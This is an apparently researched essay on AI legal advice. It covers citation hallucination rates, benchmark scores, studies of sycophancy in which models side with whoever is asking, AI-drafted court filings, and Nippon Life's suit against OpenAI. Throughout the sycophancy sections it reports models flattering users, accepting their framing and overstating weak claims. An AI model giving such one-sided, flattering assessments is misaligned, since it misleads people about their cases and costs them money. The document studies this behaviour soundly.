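*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives an example of a wrong answer whose source and quotation could both be accurate. A person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The rule on appeals sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but its next paragraph allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An assistant that cites the first paragraph has found a real rule on the right topic but given the wrong deadline. Someone who got that answer on day 40 might abandon an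 appeal they could still bring.

A source can also be out of date or come from the wrong jurisdiction. Liu and colleagues note that CourtListener, a large free database of American rulings, does not show whether a ruling is still good law. Williams (2026) reports in *From Process to Evidence* that a New York judge has complained of AI-written filings that ignore controlling decisions by the state's appeals courts. Search can return the right document in these cases, but the model still has to work out which law applies. Drozdov and colleagues found that questions about whether a rule was still valid were no harder than average. The hardest questions required a model to reconcile several authorities or choose between conflicting ones. The average success rate was 20.4% on these questions and 29.9% on the rest.

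When a search finds nothing useful, a model trained to guess may answer from memory. Free databases have gaps, so a failed search does not prove that a case is fake. Liu and colleagues' test material included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Even if every citation is real and accurate, the answer may leave out a ruling that matters. Williams points out that nobody can find that omission by checking the answer without doing the research again.

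### How often current models are wrong

In 2025, Magesh and colleagues published a test of commercial legal research tools, some of which their makers had advertised as free of hallucinations. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries. Lawyers still quote these figures, although the products tested are now old.

Liu and colleagues gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match its reference number. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The rise shows that newer models are not always better at this. But the study includes no model from 2026, so it doesn't contradict Charlotin's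 view that better models explain much of this year's fall in recorded cases.

The most recent scores on *Legal Research Bench* (2026) come from Vals AI, the company that built it. On 5 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77% of questions fully right, twelve points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Many of its other answers were mostly correct but lacked something the lawyers considered essential, so the remaining 44% were not all hallucinations. The test also grades answers in a way that Kalai and colleagues criticize, because an honest "I could not find this" scores zero, just like a confident mistake.

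Lawyers make mistakes too. LegalTech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that AI tools were more accurate at legal research than the participating lawyers in a separate comparison in October 2025. The three largest legal research platforms did not take part.

People in disputes will often get worse results than these scores suggest. Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 52 minutes and $8.74 per question, while someone using a free chatbot usually gets an answer in seconds. Lawyers also wrote the questions, so the relevant facts were already included. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) argues that ordinary people leave facts out or bury them in a long story. It cites a 2025 study in which models assumed a missing fact without saying so 41.1% of the time, and another study which found that training models to reason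 made them 24% less likely, on average, to decline to answer when they should.

### One eviction question

*AI & tenancy advice* (2026), by Brendan Ross, describes how an Australian tenants' organization asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot a question a tenant might ask, without signing in. The imaginary tenant rented in New South Wales, and the landlord wanted to move back in and had given 41 days' notice by text message. The tenant asked when they had to leave.

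Ross looked for five things in each answer. All three assistants correctly explained that notice by text is usually invalid unless the tenant has agreed to it, and linked to reliable government websites. They did worse on the documents a landlord must provide. ChatGPT and Copilot left out a required information statement, and ChatGPT also omitted the landlord's evidence. Gemini came closest but said the evidence had to be a statutory declaration, a formal sworn statement. None of its sources included this requirement, and a tenant who believed it might ignore a valid notice.

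The required notice is 60 days for a tenant on a fixed term of six months or less, and 90 days otherwise. The question did not give the length of the term. Gemini's answer stated that more information was needed, but the answers from ChatGPT and Copilot implied that the notice period was always 90 days. The mistake would not have mattered here, because 41 days is too short in either case, but it could matter a great deal to a tenant with 70 days' notice.

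Gemini and Copilot explained the last point, that a tenant does not have to leave without a tribunal order. ChatGPT suggested that the tenant challenge the notice at the tribunal, which is possible but, according to Ross, rarely the next step.

The test used only one question, and Ross works for an organization that favours human advice, so it can't be used to rank the assistants or estimate an error rate. But it shows what can go wrong after a successful search. Ross reports no invented case or fake link, so a tenant who opened every source would have found a real page.

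### How small error rates add up

A filing usually needs more than one citation. If each citation is independently 98% likely to be real, a filing with ten citations has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98^10) of including at least one false one, and a filing with thirty has about a 45% chance. At the 6.57% error rate that Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, the chance with ten citations would be about 49%.

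Errors are not fully independent in practice, because one mistaken idea about the law can produce several false citations in the same document. If the overall error rate stays the same, this clustering leaves more documents with no false citations. But Liu and colleagues also found that newer models put more citations in each document, so the risk of a filing containing a false citation can grow even if the risk per citation stays the same.

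Small error rates also add up across whole legal tasks. Vals AI reports that on a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the individual requirements but met every requirement in only 27.1% of tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra met 94.6% of the requirements, and all of them in 16.3% of tasks. For a list of ten citations to have only a 1% chance of including a false one, each citation would have to be about 99.9% likely to be real.

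## Why does a model tend to take its user's side?

An answer can mislead an outside reader even if all its citations are real and accurate. Suppose a tenant tells an assistant that her landlord has ignored three messages about mould, and asks who is in the right. She doesn't mention that she twice refused to let his builder in. The assistant correctly describes the landlord's duty to make repairs and concludes that he has broken it. If she sends this to the landlord or a tribunal as ChatGPT's view of the dispute, checking the law won't reveal that she left out her refusals.

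The answer may favour her because the model wasn't told about the refused visits. If so, adding them to the prompt would correct it. Sycophancy is another possible cause, and then adding the visits might do little, because the model might have favoured her even with the full story. Or she may have asked for the strongest argument on her side and got it, in which case the answer needs correcting only if somebody mistakes it for an assessment.

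### One account of the dispute

A model can look up housing law but not the landlord's side of the story, and it often lacks part of the tenant's side too. In a study that Lou and Shin cite, lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts on a mock court website, and the lay people were less effective at reporting legally relevant details. Such omissions are often innocent, since a tenant who doesn't know that refusing access can affect a repair claim has no reason to mention the refusal.

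*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models question a client as a good lawyer would. Legal experts wrote two versions of the facts for each of 461 Chinese and American court cases, one as the client believed them and one as the court found them. A simulated client answered the model's questions based on the client's version. The model had up to ten exchanges with the client before it wrote a legal analysis.

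GPT-5.5, the best of the 26 models, gathered 84% of the facts but asked only 58% of the questions that the experts considered necessary. The conversation supported about 93% of the claims in its analyses, but the model handled only 58% of the facts consistently with the court's record. Its analyses therefore mostly reflected what the client had said, which often differed from what the court found. The models also did worse with clients who deferred to them or volunteered little, and those clients probably need the most help.

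Zhang and colleagues describe one model that accepted a client's mistaken legal theory, asked questions that invited the client to confirm it, and put the theory into its analysis. They call this sycophancy, but a model that has heard only the client's version could reach the client's conclusion without any bias towards the client. Their test doesn't cleanly separate these two explanations. AI models also graded the results, which is a reason for some caution about the exact scores.

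A user may also supply false material, such as another chatbot's analysis that cites an invented ruling. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tested models on false information that looks authoritative. Accuracy on legal questions fell from 35.7% to 14.8% as the amount of misleading material grew, a steeper fall than on medical questions. Larger models were more easily misled than smaller ones. If a user pastes one chatbot's answer into another for a second opinion, the second chatbot may therefore simply agree with the first.

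### When the model has both accounts

To separate sycophancy from missing facts, an experimenter has to keep the facts the same and change only who is asking. Christian and Mazor (2026) did this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, using 60 disputes over matters such as overhanging trees, loans, inheritances and a roommate's dirty dishes. Every prompt contained both parties' full accounts. For each dispute, the prompts differed only in the order of the accounts and which one was labeled "my side". The model had to answer "You" or "Them".

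Swapping which party in a dispute was labelled the user moved GPT-4.1's preference by an average of 9.34 logits (units of the natural logarithm of the odds). A model that judged only the content would choose the same party either way. In an evenly balanced dispute, a 9.34-logit shift would raise the chance that the model sides with a given party from about 1% to about 99%. The shift was 16.1 logits for Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, which leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them.

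Missing facts can't explain this result, because the models had both accounts every time. However, both models are old by now, and they couldn't say "it depends" in a one-word answer.

Asking a model to be fair did not reliably remove its bias. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and became biased against the user by 5.94 logits on average. Instructions to ignore which party was the user, or to imagine not knowing, reduced the bias but did not remove it. A prompt that asks for an "honest, unbiased opinion" should therefore give an outside reader little reassurance.

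Hiding the user's identity worked better. Christian and Mazor gave a fresh copy of the model the same dispute between, for example, "Person D" and "Person Q", then showed the copy's verdict to the model that knew who the user was. GPT-4.1 followed the verdict in 83% of cases when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. They interpret the gap as a sign that the model was sometimes knowingly sycophantic. The evidence for that seems weak, since the bias they had already measured could produce a seven-point gap even if the model was unaware of it. A user who wants a fair reading can use the same method by describing the dispute as one between two strangers, provided they can state the other side's case properly.

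### How often models side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared 11 models with people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (preprint October 2025; *Science*, March 2026). On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some prompts came from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. In 2,000 posts where readers had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

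A model that disagrees with Reddit voters may simply have different standards, so *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a side-swap test, which gives a model the same dispute twice, each time from a different party. GPT-4o retold 1,591 posts, whose writers the forum had cleared, from the other person's point of view. Each tested model saw one version at a time and judged whether the narrator was in the wrong. On average, the 11 models cleared both narrators in 48% of the conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and as high as 68% for a small Llama model.

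In one such pair, a 15-year-old is angry that his mother went out for drinks without making dinner, while the mother describes "a much-needed night" with colleagues. Her wording already presents the outing as justified. A model that clears both narrators may therefore be responding to differences in how the story is told, as well as favouring whoever is asking. When *ELEPHANT* rewrote the prompts in the third person, GPT-4o's rate fell only from 40% to 35%, and the rates of two Llama models barely changed. The drop would probably have been bigger if the bias came mainly from knowing which person was the user. In ordinary use, where the model gets only one side, the way the user tells the story probably matters a great deal.

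Results for newer models are mixed. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran the side-swap test on 1,000 of these pairs in spring 2026. They tested each model through its consumer website and through the developer interface (API), which researchers usually test. The table shows the share of conflicts in which each model cleared both sides.

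| Model | Developer interface | Consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

The developer-interface figures for the three American models show no clear improvement, as they are close to those for the models' 2025 predecessors. The consumer figures matter more here, because a tenant or policyholder will almost always use the website or app. For the American models, the consumer figures were about twice the developer-interface figures. Companies add their own instructions and other features to their consumer products, but Klem and Peters could not establish what caused the difference.

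Other work is more encouraging. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) notes that recent benchmarks show sycophancy weakening in the newest models. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) extended the *ELEPHANT* test to DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and found less sycophancy. These findings may be compatible with the less encouraging ones, because sycophancy covers several behaviours. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark of agreement with factual claims but the least sycophantic on *ELEPHANT*. So a model could get better at defending a correct date against a user's objection without getting better at judging a quarrel.

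### What approval rewards

A model tends to take its user's side partly because of how it is trained. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues examined three collections of such comparisons. Among answers to requests for advice, 38% of the preferred ones validated the user's feelings or point of view, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The gap is small, but training on many thousands of comparisons can reinforce it.

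Raters' preferences don't obviously explain why models accept the user's framing of a situation, because preferred answers were no more likely than rejected ones to accept it. A simpler explanation is that the model has to continue from the user's account. *ELEPHANT* also included 3,777 statements with a built-in assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", and the models failed to challenge the assumption in 86% of cases. Questions in legal disputes often contain such assumptions too. Dela Torre, whose AI-assisted filings led Nippon Life to sue OpenAI, had asked ChatGPT whether she had been "gaslit", a word that already assigns blame.

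### When the user asked for an argument

Some answers are one-sided because the user asked for a one-sided argument. The expert who asked ChatGPT to show that 3M was "0% at fault" did this. A model that supplies such an argument is not being sycophantic, because nobody asked it for an assessment. The harm comes later, when someone else reads the argument without the prompt and mistakes it for an assessment.

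Suppose a tenant asks a model for a forceful letter about mould, likes it, and then types "So do I have a good case?" The conversation now contains a page of argument in her favour and nothing on the other side. She may mistake the model's answer for a second opinion on the letter, when the letter has partly shaped that answer. Asking in a new conversation, with the landlord's likely response included, would be a better test.

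### What agreement does to the person in the dispute

The *Science* study also measured the effect on users. In the most realistic of its three experiments, 800 Americans recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model over eight turns. Cheng and colleagues set up one version to endorse the user's actions about as often as commercial assistants do, and another to disapprove of them. People who talked to the endorsing version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

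The effects were larger in two experiments with 1,605 people who imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply. Participants' letters to the other person contained an apology or an admission of fault 75% of the time after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one. The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

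The experiments had no neutral version for comparison, so some of the difference may come from a model's criticism making people more contrite, rather than its flattery making them less so. They also measured intentions and letters about personal conflicts, not whether anyone settled a legal claim. Still, a tenant who feels more certain of being right seems less likely to accept a compromise, and an answer that ignores the landlord's position won't prepare her for his arguments.

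### How far people trust the advice

In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), lay people read short pieces of legal advice, some by lawyers and some by a language model. When they didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice. One possible reason is that lawyers tend to hedge, give both sides and warn against certainty. The experimenters had also asked for a brief summary, which is not how lawyers normally advise. The result may therefore reflect how people like advice to be written more than whose advice is better, but it suggests a balanced answer can put readers off.

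People are more cautious about legal AI when asked directly. One respondent quoted in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a public opinion study, would "never rely on it in a legal dispute", while another would use it to find points they had overlooked. But people may not act as they say. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users, concludes that usually nobody checks AI legal advice before people act on it, and that they find it credible because of its form.

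In one of the *Science* experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI system and others that a person had written it. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from AI, but it changed their judgment of the conflict just as much. Labeling an answer as AI-written might therefore do little to correct a user's view of their own case.

These studies tested people receiving advice, not landlords or claims handlers who are sent an opponent's printout and have good reason to doubt it. But the studies help explain why users send such printouts. Participants in the *Science* study often called the model that agreed with them "objective", "fair" or "honest", even when it had only echoed their view. Someone who believes that will naturally present its answer as an independent finding.

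### The case for a partisan helper

The tenant might object that she never asked for a neutral judge. Her landlord may have an agent and a solicitor, while the assistant may be the only help she can afford. If it stays neutral, she will have no one to argue her side.

That is a good argument for letting an assistant write her a persuasive letter. The letter can put her strongest points first and leave the landlord to raise the refused visits, as long as it contains nothing false or misleading. The landlord knows that a letter in her name comes from the other side.

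The objection doesn't justify telling her that a weak claim is strong. A lawyer who argues a case forcefully in public should still tell the client in private what is wrong with it, because the client has to decide whether to pursue it. Suppose her claim is for £2,000, a hearing would cost her £300 in fees and lost wages, and the landlord offers £800 to settle. If her chance of winning is 30%, going ahead is worth 0.3 × £2,000 − £300, or £300 on average, so she should take the offer. If the assistant tells her the chance is 80%, going ahead appears to be worth £1,300, so she turns the offer down and ends up £500 worse off on average.

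It would probably make her a worse advocate too. The landlord will surely mention the refused visits, and a helper who never asked about them can't help her explain them. Perhaps she was ill, or the builder came without notice.

A harder objection is that the tenant's landlord might get to read a frank assessment, since a court may refuse to treat chats with a public assistant as privileged, as in *Heppner*. That is a reason for her to be careful about where she asks. False reassurance would not protect her, because he could still get to read her prompts and she would have decided based on bad information.

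It also wouldn't help her if developers removed sycophancy by making assistants discouraging, as GPT-4.1 became when Christian and Mazor told it not to favour the user. If she had an 80% chance of winning and the assistant told her it was 30%, she would accept £800 for a claim worth £1,300 and lose the same £500.

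## Does AI-written material help people in disputes?

Someone could still be better off with a flattering assistant than with no help at all. The largest relevant studies use American federal court records, which show who filed each case and how it ended.

### More people are suing without lawyers

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied about 2.8 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without a lawyer brought 11.33% of the cases before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 16.94% after it, with a share of 22.3% in the last quarter of the data. Their average filings rose from 4,152 cases a quarter before the release to 6,423 after it. Cases filed with a lawyer fell by 3%, which is not clear evidence that people were replacing lawyers with chatbots.

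The share had been rising by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. After ChatGPT appeared, it rose by about 3 points a year with no sudden jump, as one would expect if people gradually learned to use a new tool. Civil rights cases and miscellaneous claims under federal statutes had the largest increases.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found a similar rise in records going back to 2005. The rise came almost entirely from plaintiffs and was concentrated in types of case where self-representation was already common, such as civil rights and foreclosure. It was barely visible in fields like patents.

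Neither study proves that AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points to growing household debt and missed payments, and notes that self-represented filings also rose after the 2008 financial crisis. But people who fall behind on debts mostly get sued rather than sue, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly. The response also notes that in 2025, federal agencies that used to bring cases on the public's behalf cut back and left people to sue for themselves. This explanation is stronger and could account for part of that year's increase, though the increase had begun earlier.

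### How the AI-style complaints fared

Cohen-Sasson then looked at 12,842 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, from self-represented plaintiffs in the two categories with the largest increases. He had no way to ask the plaintiffs whether they had used AI, so he measured three features of the writing:

- how much sentence length varied (AI text tends to be more even)
- how often words typical of AI text appeared
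- how varied the vocabulary was (AI text tends to repeat words less)

He ranked the complaints by how closely they resembled AI text on each feature and flagged those whose average rank was above the 75th percentile. Some complaints from before ChatGPT were also flagged, so he subtracted their share. This left an excess of 13.9% among later complaints that people wrote freely and 4.3% among those on a court's standard form. The quarterly rate of flagged complaints rose closely with ChatGPT's number of users, which suggests that the method detects AI drafting overall, though it can't establish who wrote any particular complaint.

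The flagged complaints looked more like lawyers' work, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words compared with 4.4 in the others, but they did not do better in court. The table covers freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Won by the plaintiff, where there was a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |
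| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |

The dismissal rates exclude settlements and cases that plaintiffs dropped, and come from 406 flagged and 1,911 unflagged cases that had ended. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. The win rates are much less informative, because they are based on about 3 wins in 47 judgments for flagged cases and 28 in 333 for unflagged ones.

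### Why this does not show that AI lost the cases

AI may have changed who sues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people would have sued without AI and judges would have dismissed 54 of their cases. AI improves their complaints, so judges dismiss only 50. But another 50 people now sue, mostly with weaker claims, and judges dismiss 42 of their cases. The dismissal rate rises from 54% to 61%, even though four of the original cases and eight of the new ones avoid dismissal because of AI. The larger share of first-time plaintiffs among the flagged complaints fits this explanation, but it doesn't show whether their claims were weaker.

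Timing could also produce a gap. Flags became more common over time, so the flagged cases are newer on average, and only the quickest new cases have ended. Suppose half of all cases end in dismissal after six months and half in settlement after eighteen. Among cases filed a year before the data end, every finished one would be a dismissal. Cohen-Sasson warns that many recent cases are still pending, and comparing only cases filed since ChatGPT's release doesn't remove the problem.

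The share of complaints that were flagged also varied by court, from 15% in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, to 33% in the Tenth, around the Rocky Mountains. The comparison of dismissal rates does not adjust for this variation, which would widen the gap if courts with more flagged complaints also dismiss more cases.

Finally, the method flags text that still looks like AI output. Someone who used an assistant to understand the rules and then wrote the complaint themselves would probably not be flagged. The flagged group may therefore contain more people who pasted in a draft without much thought, in which case their results wouldn't reflect how careful users fare.

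AI may still have hurt some of these plaintiffs. A federal complaint has to allege facts that make the claim plausible, and extra citations can't make up for missing facts. Cohen-Sasson also suggests that AI sycophancy may persuade people to file weak claims. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, he said that AI removes two filters: the effort of drafting a complaint, and the lawyer who might have warned that the case was weak. His data can't distinguish between these explanations.

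### A second study with a less gloomy result

Shah and Levy randomly sampled 1,600 federal complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. It flagged 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026.

The share of self-represented plaintiffs who use AI may well be higher than 18%, because the sample includes complaints by lawyers and comes from an archive with too few complaints by people without them. Georgetown Law objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram did not test it on legal text. But Shah and Levy also ran Pangram on 800 older complaints, and it wrongly flagged only one, which largely answers the objection. Some AI detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language more often, and the test is weaker evidence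 on that risk because the archive has relatively few complaints by people without lawyers.

Shah and Levy compared outcomes in all self-represented cases before and after AI, without using the detector. They counted only cases that ended within 180 days and left out any filed too recently to have had that long. This largely avoids the timing problem in Cohen-Sasson's comparison but ignores slower cases. Dismissals rose from about 60% of the cases to 63%, settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and outright losses fell from 19% to 13%. Plaintiffs and defendants without lawyers still won less than 1%.

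The two studies are compatible. Flagged complaints made up less than a fifth of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's main comparison, so a 7.5-point gap would raise the overall dismissal rate by only about one point. Cases nearly doubled while the mix of outcomes in Shah and Levy's study stayed fairly stable. That mix should have become much worse if AI had mainly brought in hopeless claims, so this is the best evidence so far that many of the new claims are about as good as the old ones.

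### Signs of benefit

A stable mix of outcomes also means more people get something. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Dismissals by judges rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, so there were two or three extra dismissals for every extra settlement. Nobody knows how many of the extra settlements or dismissals AI caused. The records also don't show what the settlements were worth, and some defendants may have paid a small sum because fighting a weak claim would have cost more.

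Some judges find AI-assisted filings easier to read. Williams credits Shah and Levy with the point that AI can make an incoherent filing legible, but Shah and Levy did not measure clarity and left the quality of complaints to later work. The evidence comes from judges such as Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado. She told Kim (*How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits*, 2026) that she gets through motions drafted with AI faster than those litigants write themselves, although she has to watch for invented cases. People who have rehearsed with a chatbot also answer her questions more confidently. Braswell thinks she can probably do more for people when their arguments are clearer.

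Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, told Law360 Pulse that he contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organizations before he and his son sued four universities for racial discrimination in admissions. None took the case. Zhong and his son used AI to draft the complaints and later partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. Without AI, Zhong, who speaks English as a second language, realistically would not have sued. Partly defeating the motion is an achievement for someone without a lawyer, but he hasn't won yet.

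Court statistics may miss many successes in Vermont. Starting in 2023, people waiting on immigration applications shared instructions online for using AI to sue the federal agency over delays. One guide suggested drafting the papers with Copilot and paying a lawyer $150 to improve them. Self-represented cases in Vermont's federal court rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal year 2024. The immigration applicants mostly wanted a decision. If the agency decides an application soon after being sued, the applicant can drop the case satisfied, but Cohen-Sasson's win rate would not include it as a win.

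AI also appears to have hurt some people's cases. A defence lawyer told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI's help, until the court threw out the whole case. He thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer. In California, a person who had slipped in a shop demanded $700,000, far more than the claim was worth. When Judge Allison Goddard asked whether the figure came from ChatGPT, the plaintiff could only mumble "Well …", according to Kim. Goddard explained the law and suggested a lower sum.

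None of this evidence comes from a randomized trial, which would offer an assistant to some people at random, such as tenants facing eviction, and compare their results with everyone else's. Researchers have run such trials with human help. Both court studies cite one, a 2013 study by Greiner and colleagues of partial legal assistance in a Massachusetts court. Shah and Levy cite it as evidence that legal help improves outcomes, while Cohen-Sasson cites it among works that doubt whether surface-level help does. If partial help works less well than a lawyer who handles the whole case, a chatbot that only drafts a complaint might achieve little even if the draft is good.

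### The work of reading it all

People can generate a long complaint with AI in minutes, but an official has to read it. In November 2026 the Guardian described an "AI clog" in British public bodies. BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, a summary of the article, reports that complaints to councils that once ran to two pages are often ten times longer, and some reach 200 pages. At two minutes a page, an official would need 4 minutes to read two pages, 40 minutes to read 20 and nearly seven hours to read 200.

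A Labour MP's caseworker told the Guardian that about half of the emails her office receives involve AI, though this is an impression rather than a count. In Wales, Rhondda Cynon Taf council has also noticed more complaints about social services that were probably written with AI (Lewis, 2026, *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*).

Long letters can hurt the people who send them. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office finds that AI-written requests for official information are often repetitive and may contain invented material, which makes it harder for staff to work out what the person wants. 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the Guardian's article, also reports that some institutions now limit the length of complaints or require a fixed template, and that Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarize long emails and draft first replies.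 A word limit seems the better first step, because it saves reading time without adding a second model that could miss an important sentence.

At least one of the increases in these accounts was small. Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, 5% more than its previous peak.

Complaints to England's Housing Ombudsman, which deals mainly with social landlords, rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025. Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which handles complaints about banks, lenders and credit reports, rose fivefold over the same period. Both figures come from *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article about Chris Schmitz's research on what he calls "agentic flooding", a surge of AI-assisted applications and complaints to public services. According to Коммерсантъ's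 *The Guardian* (2026), researchers at the Hertie School, a university in Berlin, and at two AI research organizations, the Cooperative AI Foundation and GovAI, also use the term.

Schmitz examined 84 possible surges in volume across 11 jurisdictions, from welfare applications to court appeals. In most of them, volumes were roughly flat until 2022, then rose faster and faster and had not yet slowed. He does not claim that AI caused the increases. The same pattern in so many countries makes a purely local explanation unlikely, but because he collected only possible surges, his examples don't show how many services had none. The American figure is also hard to interpret because household debt was rising too, which gives people more to complain about.

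### Who gains and who pays

Freedman (2026), in *Drowning in slop*, argues that governments ration demand by making procedures hard to use, often deliberately, and that AI stops this from working. Difficulty is a poor way to choose between claims because it favours people with time, education and patience over people with good cases. Some of the additional complaints may therefore be valid ones that people would not have made before, such as those of a tenant who has a leaking roof but doesn't write well.

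The poorest people may not be the main beneficiaries, though. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who had their court fees waived because they could not afford them fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. But multiplying those shares by his average quarterly filings suggests that the number of such plaintiffs rose by about 30%, so AI may be helping poor people too.

Much of the extra work falls on courts and opponents. By the second quarter of 2025, a self-represented case produced an average of 23.3 entries on the court's record in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. The number of cases also grew, and Shah and Levy calculate that the total number of these entries per court had risen by 158%. Entries per case also rose by 23% where both sides had lawyers, so self-represented litigants are not the only ones producing more paperwork.

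A man named Sauve used ChatGPT and Claude to refile a dismissed case in Minnesota with 50 additional documents. Staff had to read and enter each one before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case again in a 14-page ruling. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports that Schiltz considers the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts". Sauve lives in his car, so a fine would achieve little. An opponent who wins an order for legal costs faces the same problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *AI generated claims become litigation pressure* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, acknowledges that some plaintiffs will never pay and recommends seeking such orders partly as a deterrent.

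The extra work could make other claimants wait longer. No delay has shown up so far in the federal courts, where the share of cases that end within 180 days is about the same as before the pandemic. Judges and staff seem to be handling the extra work, but they may not keep up if filings keep growing. Smaller bodies may have less spare capacity, and New Zealand landlords already complain of longer waits for simple rent claims.

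On balance, this evidence favors letting people use assistants. More people are bringing claims, the mix of outcomes has not clearly worsened, and some judges understand the claims better. Assistants also cause problems, but these come largely from long, repetitive or unchecked material, which a court or council can restrict without asking who wrote it. A page limit would have spared Schiltz's staff most of Sauve's 50 documents and still let him sue.

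### What the records leave out

Court records begin when somebody sues, so they miss disputes that end earlier. An assistant may be most useful in those disputes, such as when a landlord repairs a roof after one firm letter or an insurer pays after an appeal. The records also miss people whom a chatbot talked out of a claim, whether the claim was hopeless or good.

Neither study measured how much money people gained or lost after fees and time off work, whether they turned down better offers, or what their opponents spent. The studies also did not cover state courts, which handle more than 90% of American civil cases, including most disputes over rent and debt. Williams found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of the legal writing AI produces for them.

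Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that no one has been able to establish whether AI is driving lawsuits that would otherwise never have reached a court. Without knowing this, nobody can tell whether a plaintiff whose AI-drafted complaint failed lost a case they could have won or got a hearing they would otherwise never have had.

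## Who is legally responsible when the answer is wrong?

Courts that penalize false AI-written material usually penalize the person who filed it, not the company whose assistant wrote it. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America has sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, over documents that Graciela Dela Torre filed against the insurer. Nippon wants a federal court in Chicago to make OpenAI pay as well.

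### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Dela Torre had disability insurance from Nippon through her employer. Nippon accepted her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019, then stopped paying in November 2021 because it decided she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She sued, and they settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her, she gave up every claim connected with the policy, and the court dismissed her case "with prejudice", meaning she could not bring it again.

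The following account comes from the complaint Nippon Life (2026) filed against OpenAI that March, and much of it is still only alleged. In January 2025, Dela Torre told her lawyer that the settlement might rest on errors or missing documents and that she wanted to challenge it. He replied that there were no such errors and nobody could reopen the case. She allegedly uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted", or manipulated into doubting her own judgment. ChatGPT allegedly answered that she was, saying the lawyer had dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility.

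She asked about the lawyer's manner, but she needed to know whether he was right about the law. She dismissed her lawyers and on 22 January filed a motion to reopen the case, arguing that they had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. Nippon says ChatGPT drafted the motion. On 13 February the judge denied it, writing that her second thoughts were "not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

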